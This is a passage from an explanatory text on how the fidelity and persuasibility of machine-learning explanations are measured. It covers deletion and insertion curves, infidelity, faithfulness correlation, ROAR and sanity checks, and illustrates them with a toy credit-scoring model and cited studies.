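For images, evaluators usually follow the output as they remove more and more of the picture. *RISE* (2018) introduced the two standard curves. For the *deletion* curve, the evaluator removes the pixels in order of importance, most important first, and plots the model's probability for its original answer. A good ranking makes the curve drop quickly, so the area under it is small. For the *insertion* curve, the evaluator starts from an uninformative image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes this curve rise quickly, so the area is large. In symbols,

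$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x \setminus T_i\big), \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x_0 \cup T_i\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $T_i$ contains the $i$ most important ones, and $x_0$ is the uninformative starting point. (This AUC has nothing to do with the one that measures how well a model ranks borrowers.)

The credit model has three informative orders, since $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable:

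| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.767 |
| $c, a, b$ | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.700 |
| $a, c, b$ | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.833 |

We can also express deletion as the average drop from 0.9, as AOPC does. This is 0.467 for $a, b, c$ and 0.4 for $c, a, b$, so $a, b, c$ is the better order, even though $c$ beat $a$ on comprehensiveness when we removed a single feature. Removing one missed payment changes nothing, so we see how much the model relied on having at least one only after removing the second. The order $a, c, b$ has the worst deletion score but the best insertion score.

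*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because the first deletions leave an image close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image, such as a black square. It also finds that sharply focused heatmaps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion.

Some papers use "deletion" for a different procedure. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses a formula that removes the *least* important features first. If deletion and insertion also use the same replacement for missing pixels, the deletion area is 1 minus the insertion area and adds no information. In practice the replacements differ, since evaluators normally paint deleted pixels black but start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Anyone comparing deletion scores between papers should check both the removal order and the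 replacement.

A full curve needs one query per feature, which means 17 queries for the German Credit forest and 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Møller and colleagues show that a random sample of points on the curve is enough to estimate the area. By their bound, if the scores lie between 0 and 1, about 185 points put the estimate within 0.1 of the true area at least 95% of the time, however many pixels the image has. The curves suit explanations that rank every feature better than those that name a set of important features without ranking them.

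### Predicting the size of the drop

The curves use only the order of the features, but an attribution also gives each feature an amount. If SHAP assigns 0.3 to a missed payment, a reader may expect a particular change in the model's output, and several tests check such expectations.

The simplest check is whether an explanation's numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score with all inputs removed. Sarpong and Commey list this among measures of fidelity, but note that methods like SHAP pass it automatically. The Shapley values sum to 0.8, as they should, but so do 0, 0 and 0.8, which are clearly wrong.

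*Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, checks the predicted drop for many different changes to the input:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a randomly chosen change, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop that the attribution $\phi$ implies, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower score is better. The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attributions must be slopes. In the credit model every feature changes by 1, so slopes and contributions are the same. But for a balance that falls by 100 marks, the evaluator must first divide SHAP's contribution by 100 to get a slope.

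*Faithfulness correlation* comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The evaluator fixes a number of features, draws random subsets $S$ of that size, sets each subset to a baseline, and computes

$$\mu = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S \to \text{baseline}]})\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1. The baseline might be the average of the training data or an input for which the model outputs about zero.

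The results for our two explanations depend entirely on how many features we remove at once:

| Test | Shapley (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | Occlusion (0, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, one feature removed | −1 | 1 |
| Correlation, two features removed | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity, one feature removed | 0.06 | 0 |
| Infidelity, two features removed | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Infidelity, all three removed | 0 | 0.36 |

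For the same model and applicant, the Shapley values get the worst possible correlation when we remove one feature at a time, because they are highest for the two features that have no effect when removed alone. When we remove two at a time, the Shapley values get a perfect correlation and occlusion gets the worst.

Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the evaluator zeroes one feature at a time, occlusion minimizes infidelity. If the changes are tiny, the plain gradient does. If the evaluator draws subsets of features with a particular set of weights that favors very small and very large subsets, the Shapley values do. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best, and an evaluator should match the changes to what the reader will do with the explanation. For example, an applicant who can fix only one problem before reapplying needs to know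 what happens when one feature changes. For images, Yeh and colleagues propose removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbors are still visible.

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both require one model query per change to the input. The German Credit forest has 6,188 subsets of five features, so evaluators normally sample them, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the sample may give an inaccurate estimate. Both tests suit attributions whose sizes are meaningful. Correlation is less strict, since multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged but would greatly increase infidelity.

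Recent benchmarks still use the names faithfulness correlation and infidelity, but sometimes with different formulas. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares explanation methods on 12 tasks with images, text and tables, using ten metrics that include deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and infidelity. Its version of infidelity is a correlation, so it no longer penalizes attributions that are ten times too large. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a related measure from the Quantus software toolkit, Faithfulness Estimate, which also ranges from −1 to 1.

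Guo and colleagues also prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics if an attribution exists whose sums track the drops as well as possible for every collection of subsets. The credit model has no such attribution, because tracking the drops from removing single features requires $c$ to have a higher value than $a$, and tracking the drops from removing pairs requires the opposite.

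### Changing the model

Perturbation tests leave the model alone. With access to its weights, an evaluator can also check whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. *Parameter randomization*, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and recomputes the explanation. The evaluator then measures how similar the two explanations are:

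$$\text{similarity}\big(\phi(f, x),\, \phi(f_{\text{random}}, x)\big)$$

A heatmap should change substantially when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. If it looks much the same, it probably reflects the image and not the network.

If we replace 0.6 and 0.2 in the credit model with 0.1 and 0.5, the Shapley values become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, and occlusion gives 0, 0 and 0.5. Both explanations change considerably, so both pass the test. A lender that tells every refused applicant "it was your missed payments" would fail, because its explanation would stay the same. Passing is weak evidence of fidelity, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

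The weight randomization test suits heatmaps of neural networks. A random forest has no comparable weights, but Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a version that retrains the model on shuffled labels, which would work for a forest. Randomizing weights requires no training, but the evaluator has to recompute every explanation for each randomized network, which can be slow. Møller and colleagues still used the test in 2026, and the heatmaps from their own method passed it.

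*ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", needs even more access. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to deal with the problem that a model's output may drop only because an altered input looks strange. The procedure is:

1. Explain the model's predictions for the whole dataset and rank the features of each case.
2. Replace the top-ranked share $t$ of the features, say 10%, with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data.
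3. Train a new model $f_t$ from scratch on the altered data.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy, $\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(f_t)$, and repeat for larger shares.

A large loss means that the top-ranked features contained information the new model couldn't get from the rest of the input. The gaps are no longer unfamiliar to the new model, because its training data contained them throughout. DeYoung and colleagues note that their AOPC scores follow a similar idea but reuse the existing model.

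Retraining also changes what we are testing. Suppose an explanation ranks missed card payments first for everyone, so we delete that column and retrain. If people who miss card payments nearly always miss loan payments too, the new model can use loan payments and accuracy barely falls. If the two rarely coincide, accuracy falls a lot. The original model's formula could be the same in both cases. ROAR therefore seems better at identifying which features carry unique information about the outcome than which ones a finished model uses.

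The retraining test also takes by far the most computation of these tests. Comparing four explanation methods at five levels of removal takes 20 training runs, and more if runs are repeated to average out chance. The test requires the training data and procedure, and it suits methods that can produce rankings for an entire dataset. Sarpong and Commey still include retraining in their 2026 outline of how researchers evaluate attributions, but none of Guo and colleagues' ten metrics involves it.

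### Testing on models whose reasons are known

If someone builds a model to have known reasons, fidelity is simple to score. The ten-feature classifiers on which LIME did well in Ribeiro and colleagues' test were decision trees and logistic regressions for reviews of books and DVDs. The score was

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of truly used features that the explanation names}}{\text{number of truly used features}}$$

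A competing method, which greedily removed the words that contributed most until the prediction changed, did much worse on the decision trees than on the regressions. Removing one word from a tree's input often has no effect, for the same reason that removing one missed payment doesn't change our applicant's result. Occlusion finds only one of the credit model's three features, so its recall is 33%, while the Shapley values find all three.

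Recall doesn't measure whether the attributed amounts are correct. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tests this with additive models, whose formulas give each feature's true contribution. For the model $0.1 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.2c$, the correct attributions for our applicant are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Those are also the Shapley values for the original credit model, in which removing $a$ doesn't change the prediction. So a method can score perfectly on additive models and still give attributions that hide an interaction.

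Another approach is to generate data with a known rule, train a model on it, and assume that an accurate model has learned the rule. This assumption can fail because the model may have reached the same answers another way. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) avoids this problem in one experiment by explaining the generating function itself instead of a trained model, then repeats the experiment with a trained model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have since extended this work from images to tables and time series. For tables, they provide the true reasons for each case, whereas earlier benchmarks relied on each feature's overall importance.

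*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* points out that agreement with human-marked reasons measures plausibility, so those reasons can't serve as the right answers when measuring fidelity.

Testing explanations against known reasons has revealed faults that measuring agreement between surrogate and model missed. Stefanowski describes experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which a focus on high fidelity proved misleading. Rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and attribution methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

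These tests need few resources once the models are built, and they work for any form of explanation for which the builder can write down a correct answer. The evaluator needs full access to the test model but no access to the model in actual use.

### What can an evaluator do with queries alone?

An outside auditor or a refused applicant usually can't see a lender's weights or training data, so they can't use parameter randomization or ROAR. An auditor can run known-reason tests, but only on their own models, and only if they know which explanation method the lender uses.

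An auditor can still use agreement, LIME's loss and all the perturbation tests if the lender returns a score for each altered application the auditor submits. The auditor can even test explanations they couldn't have produced. For example, computing integrated gradients requires access to the model's gradients, but anyone who has the resulting numbers can test them by removing features.

If the lender returns only a decision, the auditor can use the version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). For each explanation, comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the named features changes the predicted label and 0 if it doesn't. Sufficiency is 1 if the named features alone preserve the label and 0 if they don't. Higher is better for both in this version. The final scores are averages over explanations of different lengths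 and over many cases.

With the lender's cut-off at 0.5, removing $a$ or removing $c$ leaves our applicant refused, so both score 0 on comprehensiveness. The applicant is still refused if we keep only $a$, but not if we keep only $c$. We can therefore still tell from the decisions that $a$ is closer to sufficient, but no longer that the score depends more on $c$. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also compares explanations that name single words with ones that name interactions between phrases. Since a phrase contains more words, the paper adjusts the number of items in each explanation so that it removes the same number of words for all of them.

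Ribeiro and colleagues used another test that requires only queries, so it works on any black box. They randomly declared a quarter of the words in their review data untrustworthy, then checked whether each prediction would change without those words. They treated the result as the correct answer and compared it with what a simulated user would conclude from the explanation. LIME beat three alternatives on every model and both datasets.

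Suppose an auditor learns that all of the lender's records of missed payments are unreliable. Removing $a$ and $b$ lowers the applicant's score to 0.3, which changes the refusal to an approval. The Shapley values predict this correctly, since 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. Occlusion implies that the score would stay at 0.9. For a specific question like this, a test built around it seems more useful than a general fidelity score.

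Sometimes the explanation method is a black box too, and the auditor sees only the decisions and the reasons given in the letters. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) provides ways to estimate fidelity in that situation. The number of cases needed depends on how much the explanations compress the data, which roughly means how many applicants share the same explanation. If a lender uses a few dozen standard reasons, an auditor can collect many letters with the same reason and compare the decisions. The auditor can't make this comparison if every letter gives a different reason.

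## Can fidelity scores be trusted?

An auditor who runs several of these tests on the same explanations can get contradictory answers without having made a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small example. Their model has four yes-or-no features and gives a score of 20 when all four equal 1. Setting feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 to 0 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Features 1 and 2 therefore matter most by this test, but alone they produce a score of only 1, compared with 5 for features 1 and 4, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 7 for features 2 and 3.

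Here are three attributions for that case, with the best result on each test in bold:

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency loss (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution in the top row gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero when the test removes one feature at a time. But its top two features alone would produce almost none of the score. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed one at a time, yet removing both cuts the score from 20 to 1, so the attribution that ranks them highest scores best on comprehensiveness. The model is also well behaved, in that its score never falls when a feature changes from 0 to 1.

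Metrics can also conflict when applied to real models. Guo and colleagues show that two metrics give conflicting results for four explanations of an image classifier's prediction. They also prove that one explanation can sometimes be the best on ten metrics at once.

### Three choices in every metric

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form. Each metric consists of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments. In symbols,

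$$\text{Faith}(e) = \underset{\omega \sim \nu}{\mathcal{A}}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution from which the evaluator draws comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. The rewritten metric has to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Three of the eight look like this:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
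|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Drop in the score | Average (of one comparison) |
| Infidelity | Many random changes to the input | Squared gap between the implied drop and the actual drop, with a minus sign | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features, all the same size, set to a baseline | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |

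AOPC differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons, since it removes more and more features.

The table also shows that the metrics use explanations differently. Infidelity can test every explanation on the same random changes to the input, because the attribution is used only to predict the resulting drops in the model's output. In comprehensiveness, the features an explanation names determine how the input is altered, so explanations that name different features are tested on different inputs. This matters if one of those inputs is much more unusual than the other.

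### Different claims or faulty measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues don't think rival conceptions of fidelity explain why their eight metrics give different results, because all eight rely on the same kind of evidence, the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Researchers might have rival conceptions of fidelity, as people do of fairness. One researcher might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, while another might be satisfied if removing the named features lowers the score.

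Shanklin and colleagues also reject the explanation that the metrics disagree because they measure a single quantity imperfectly. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are different quantities, so computing both perfectly would not make them agree.

Fidelity is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate about the model's behavior, but nobody can check its accuracy without knowing what it claims, and most explanations don't make that clear. A list of three features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution could predict how far the model's score will drop when a feature is removed, or it could only rank the features or identify the top few. Choosing between fidelity metrics therefore requires deciding what an explanation claims, and that should depend on how people will use it.

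This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on rewriting the metrics. The case against the two rival readings is weaker. The common form only covers metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, which excludes ROAR because it retrains the model, so it's not surprising that the metrics it covers share a standard of evidence. A mechanistic interpretability researcher who wants explanations to describe the network's internal workings might reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to this family of metrics, applied to feature attributions and lists of features.

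Metrics with different formulas can still measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and a resistance thermometer measures the resistance of a wire, but both are used to measure temperature. Some disagreements between metrics also look like measurement error. For image heatmaps, the ranking of explanation methods can depend on whether the evaluator replaces deleted pixels with an average color or random colors, yet nobody reads a heatmap as a claim about only one of these replacements. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to classify such choices.

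### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deleting features usually gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data, so the output may change only because the input is strange. This common concern prompted ROAR.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a particular trained model, since replacing the features changed its output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. They think the problem is instead that people misinterpret the result. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned from data, but when an input is unlike the training data, the output depends much more on accidents, such as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights.

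One example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with a mask symbol and compares the model's outputs before and after. Since every input is one word long, every comparison uses the model's output for the mask alone, an input that never appeared in training. That output could be almost anything, and it affects every importance score.

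By this reasoning, strange inputs are less of a problem when an engineer wants to know how a model will respond to incomplete inputs it will actually receive, such as forms with missing fields.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to add a masked copy of every training example that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made the models much more robust to missing words and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six text datasets. However, the developer has to do this before releasing the model, because an auditor who retrains a lender's finished model this way will get fidelity scores for a model that the lender doesn't use.

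*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to images. Its training masks don't depend on the explanation, the image or the label, so one model is enough to compare many explanation methods. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model instead, but doesn't establish how well this works when training data is scarce. Another option is to train a separate model purely for evaluation. Hase and colleagues object that an explanation could then score well without being faithful to the model that makes the decisions.

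ROAR can score only a whole explanation method, not a single explanation, and it can give good explanations bad scores. Suppose a heatmap marks every pixel of a dog, and the evaluator paints those pixels gray. The retrained model can learn to recognize the dog-shaped hole, so its accuracy barely falls and the explanation scores badly. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that when the evaluator fills deleted pixels with a fixed value, the shape of the deleted region carries almost as much information about the class as the altered image does. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated pixel values and skips the retraining, but the evaluator has to trust those estimates.

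Researchers can also add a control without retraining the model. The method in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input and compares the result with random deletions of the same size. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) removes parts of a language model instead of parts of its input. It measures the damage from removing the most important parts, then subtracts the damage from removing an equal number of the least important ones. This should cancel out any harm caused by removal itself. When the researchers chose the parts at random, the difference was close to zero or negative.

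The same subtraction would work for inputs only if both deletions were about equally strange. Painting over a face probably makes a photograph much odder than painting over the same amount of sky. The deletions would also have to remove similar amounts of information. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the usual metrics can compare attribution methods unfairly when these amounts differ, so the paper adds a correction for the expected loss.

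Despite these repairs, ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion still rank the same explanation methods differently, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

### An edge detector wins

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning that fidelity scores may be unreliable. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test must give consistent results to be valid. They scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network, so its heatmaps can be faithful only by luck.

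When the most important pixels were removed first, the method that scored best depended on the replacement color. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored best with the dataset's average color, and SHAP scored best with random colors. The ranking reversed when the *least* important pixels were removed first, which should hardly affect the output if the heatmap is good. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition then scored best.

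Tomsett and colleagues suggest that an edge detector scores well when a test removes the least important pixels first because it gives low importance to large areas of uniform color, and painting those in the average color removes little that the network needs. Removing the most important pixels first is biased against heatmaps that focus on edges, because painting the pixels along an edge in the average color changes the edge's contrast but doesn't erase it.

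They also checked whether each metric ranked the explanation methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. Their statistic was Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking never changes, and 0 means it is random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods. A method's average score over thousands of photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether its next heatmap will be the most faithful one.

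A low alpha might only mean that SHAP really is better for some photographs and deep Taylor decomposition for others. The edge detector's win is stronger evidence against the metric, because we know the metric is wrong in that case. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one dataset, and present their results as an illustration of what *can* go wrong.

### Metrics on models with known reasons

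Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four fidelity metrics on explanations that they knew were correct. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree reaches its prediction by checking a series of pixels, so the explanation consisted of the pixels it checked, weighted by how well each check had sorted the training data. One set of images had a black background and another had a textured one. The metrics delete pixels by painting them black, which looks much less natural against a texture.

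| Metric | Score the researchers expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC for image patches) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The researchers conclude that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use, but the first column overstates the problem. The tree checked those pixels, but the weights describe how useful each check was in training, not how much the pixel affects this prediction. Changing a pixel may send the image down another branch to nearly the same output, so even a sound metric may not give a perfect correlation. For region perturbation, the highest possible score depends on how far the prediction can fall, and there's no reason to think it is 1.

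The drop in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to explain away. The researchers had to train a new tree for the textured images, but they used the same procedure to produce both sets of explanations. The obvious difference is that the deletions were stranger in the textured images.

### Damaging explanations on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer tested the metrics on an easier task, detecting when an explanation gets worse. They took the curves they had built from SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and ALE, added random noise of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own spread to some copies, and shuffled the values of others. They then counted how often each metric scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one, which would happen half the time by chance.

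| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's $R^2$ | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

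The gap between the top two is not statistically significant, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their metric is better than faithfulness correlation.

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the *damaged* explanation the better score. Both measure how far an attribution concentrates on a few features. If three features have attributions of 0.2 each, noise that turns one of them into 0.7 makes the explanation look more focused. Neither metric is supposed to measure fidelity, but benchmarks often report them next to metrics that are, and readers may assume that a better score means a better explanation. (A metric for language models' written reasoning has also run backwards: in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), reasoning that people had labeled correct and faithful got the worst average score.)

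Infidelity detected the noise but not the shuffling. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects, and infidelity mostly tests size when it is computed with small changes to the input, as theirs was. This would account for a result near 0.5, but 0.347 means that shuffling usually improved the score. One possible reason, apparently untested, is that infidelity mainly penalizes large attributions and shuffling tends to make them smaller, because a reading taken between two points on a shuffled curve averages two unrelated values. Infidelity would then detect noise, which makes attributions larger, but miss shuffling.

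Max-sensitivity did well on this test even though it doesn't measure fidelity. It measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so it detects both kinds of damage because they make the curves jagged. An explanation that gave every applicant the same numbers would get a perfect max-sensitivity score. Failing this test is therefore strong evidence against a fidelity metric, but passing it is only weak evidence for one.

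Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that their test may favor their own metric, because they damaged curves and the metric is based on curves. Damaging the attributions directly might have changed the metrics' ranking.

Evaluators usually want to know whether, say, SHAP or LIME is more faithful to a given model. They rarely have to choose between an explanation and a scrambled copy of it. The two best metrics agreed only moderately when comparing explanation methods. When both ranked the four methods for the same model and data, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.45.

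Faithfulness correlation almost always scored the better explanation higher here, yet it gave correct explanations of the decision trees only 0.30 when the images had textured backgrounds. The studies used different kinds of data, but their results are compatible, because a metric can be good at detecting damage even if its absolute values mean little. A reported faithfulness correlation of 0.6 is therefore not very informative without something to compare it with.

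### What should a fidelity report contain?

People can build models that make standard explanation methods report harmless reasons. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept the owner's explanations and fidelity scores as proof, and should run independent tests on the model the owner actually uses. Even with an ordinary model, an owner who can choose among conflicting metrics can publish whichever one makes the explanation look best. Shanklin and colleagues cite research showing that providers can exploit the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations to select ones that are hard to contest.

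Stating the claim before running the test makes this harder. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and that researchers should test hypotheses that could be false. "These three features were important" is too vague to refute. A better claim would be "giving this applicant a typical approved applicant's values for these three features lowers the predicted risk more than doing the same for three features chosen at random", because it specifies the comparison, the replacement values and the result that would refute it.

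The random features in that claim are a null explanation, one the evaluator knows is uninformative. Another null, a shuffled explanation, shows whether a metric responds only to the sizes of the attributions, as infidelity seemed to. For images, an edge detector can serve as the null, to show whether a heatmap could have come from the photograph alone. Leavitt and Morcos describe work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in which many heatmaps looked very similar to an edge detector's output. If the null scores better than the explanation, either the explanation or the metric is bad, so the score can't support the explanation.

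Hase and colleagues used a tougher control, random search, which tries many random explanations and keeps the one with the best score. Of the methods they tested, including LIME and integrated gradients, only a search method they had designed themselves consistently beat random search when given the same amount of computation.

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a single metric. But adding metrics indiscriminately brings back the contradictions between them, so the evaluator needs a reason for each one. If readers take a list of features to mean both that the prediction depended on them and that they were enough to produce it, the evaluator needs to measure comprehensiveness for the first claim and sufficiency for the second. The evaluator should report the two scores separately, because an average would hide which claim failed.

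Versions of one metric that differ only in a technical detail should agree, because they are meant to test the same claim. If SHAP beats a rival only when the evaluator replaces the deleted pixels with random colors, the evaluator shouldn't report that SHAP is more faithful.

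## How is persuasibility measured?

The easiest way to measure persuasibility is to compare an explanation with the parts of an input that people marked as reasons. Testing whether an explanation helps people requires a study in which they use it.

### Agreement with human annotation

For photographs, a common score is *intersection over union* (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. If $H$ is the region that a heatmap highlights and $B$ is the box that a person drew around the object, then

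$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H \cup B|}$$

Suppose we divide a photo of a wolf into 100 patches. The person's box covers 30 patches, the heatmap highlights 20, and 15 are in both. Together they cover 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 patches, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. But a heatmap gives every patch a number, so someone has to choose the cut-off for counting a patch as highlighted. If a lower cut-off highlighted 40 patches, 27 of them inside the box, the same heatmap would score 27/43, or 0.63. A box also includes some background at its corners. An outline of the object avoids this, and some researchers compare heatmaps with such outlines pixel by pixel.

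A *rationale* is the set of words that annotators mark in a text. If an annotator marks five words in a movie review and the explanation names four, three of which match, the intersection over union (IoU) is 3/6, or 0.5.

Agreement measures plausibility. It counts in the explanation's favor only if we assume that the model should reason as people do, and that it does. The wolf classifier breaks this assumption by relying on snow. The snow lies mostly outside the box around the wolf, so LIME's correct explanation would score close to 0, while a heatmap that wrongly highlighted the wolf would score well.

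Yang and colleagues consider annotation objective for uncontentious tasks such as finding objects in photographs, because different groups of people would draw similar boxes. Annotators might disagree on complicated tasks. For example, two loan officers could easily mark different reasons for refusing the same applicant, and the score would then depend on whose marks the researcher used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates plausibility from *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do and so has to be measured with users.

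### Response time and satisfaction

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how different kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments. Participants read a set of if-then rules about an alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, along with facts about the alien and a recommendation. They had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from their own knowledge. Every condition included an explanation, since the question would have made no sense without one, so the researchers compared versions of the rules that differed in one respect.

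Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the time readers took. Each new concept, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news, added five to eight seconds. Repeating a condition in another line added only about two. Surprisingly, readers took 12 to 15 seconds longer when the rules named a concept than when they spelled out its meaning wherever it was needed. Accuracy hardly changed, but people were less satisfied with longer rules.

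Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and added two tasks. In one, participants worked out a recommendation from the rules themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was right. Adding concepts slowed people down by about 20 seconds, making the rules longer slowed them by about 10 seconds, and repeating conditions slowed them by a few seconds at most. The pattern was similar for food and medicine and for all three tasks, though people were least accurate on the questions about changed facts.

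These results are useful to evaluators who score explanations by their size instead of testing them on people. An evaluator who only counts the lines in a set of rules, for example, would miss the effect of new concepts, which slow readers down more than extra lines do. But the concepts in these experiments were arbitrary. A loan officer who already thinks in terms of "low balance" may well understand the name faster than its definition.

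The main problem with response time as a measure of effort is that people can answer quickly either because they understand or because they aren't trying. In both studies, researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and analyzed response times only for correct answers. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, leaving 452 of 600 participants in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. This removed people who were clicking through for the money, but presumably also some who found the rules hard, so complexity may harm accuracy more than the results indicate.

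Satisfaction ratings have a related problem, because people may be rating how much work an explanation was instead of how much it helped them.

### Predicting the model

A more direct test of understanding is whether people can predict what the model will do. In *forward simulation*, they see a new input and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predict the model's output for an altered input.

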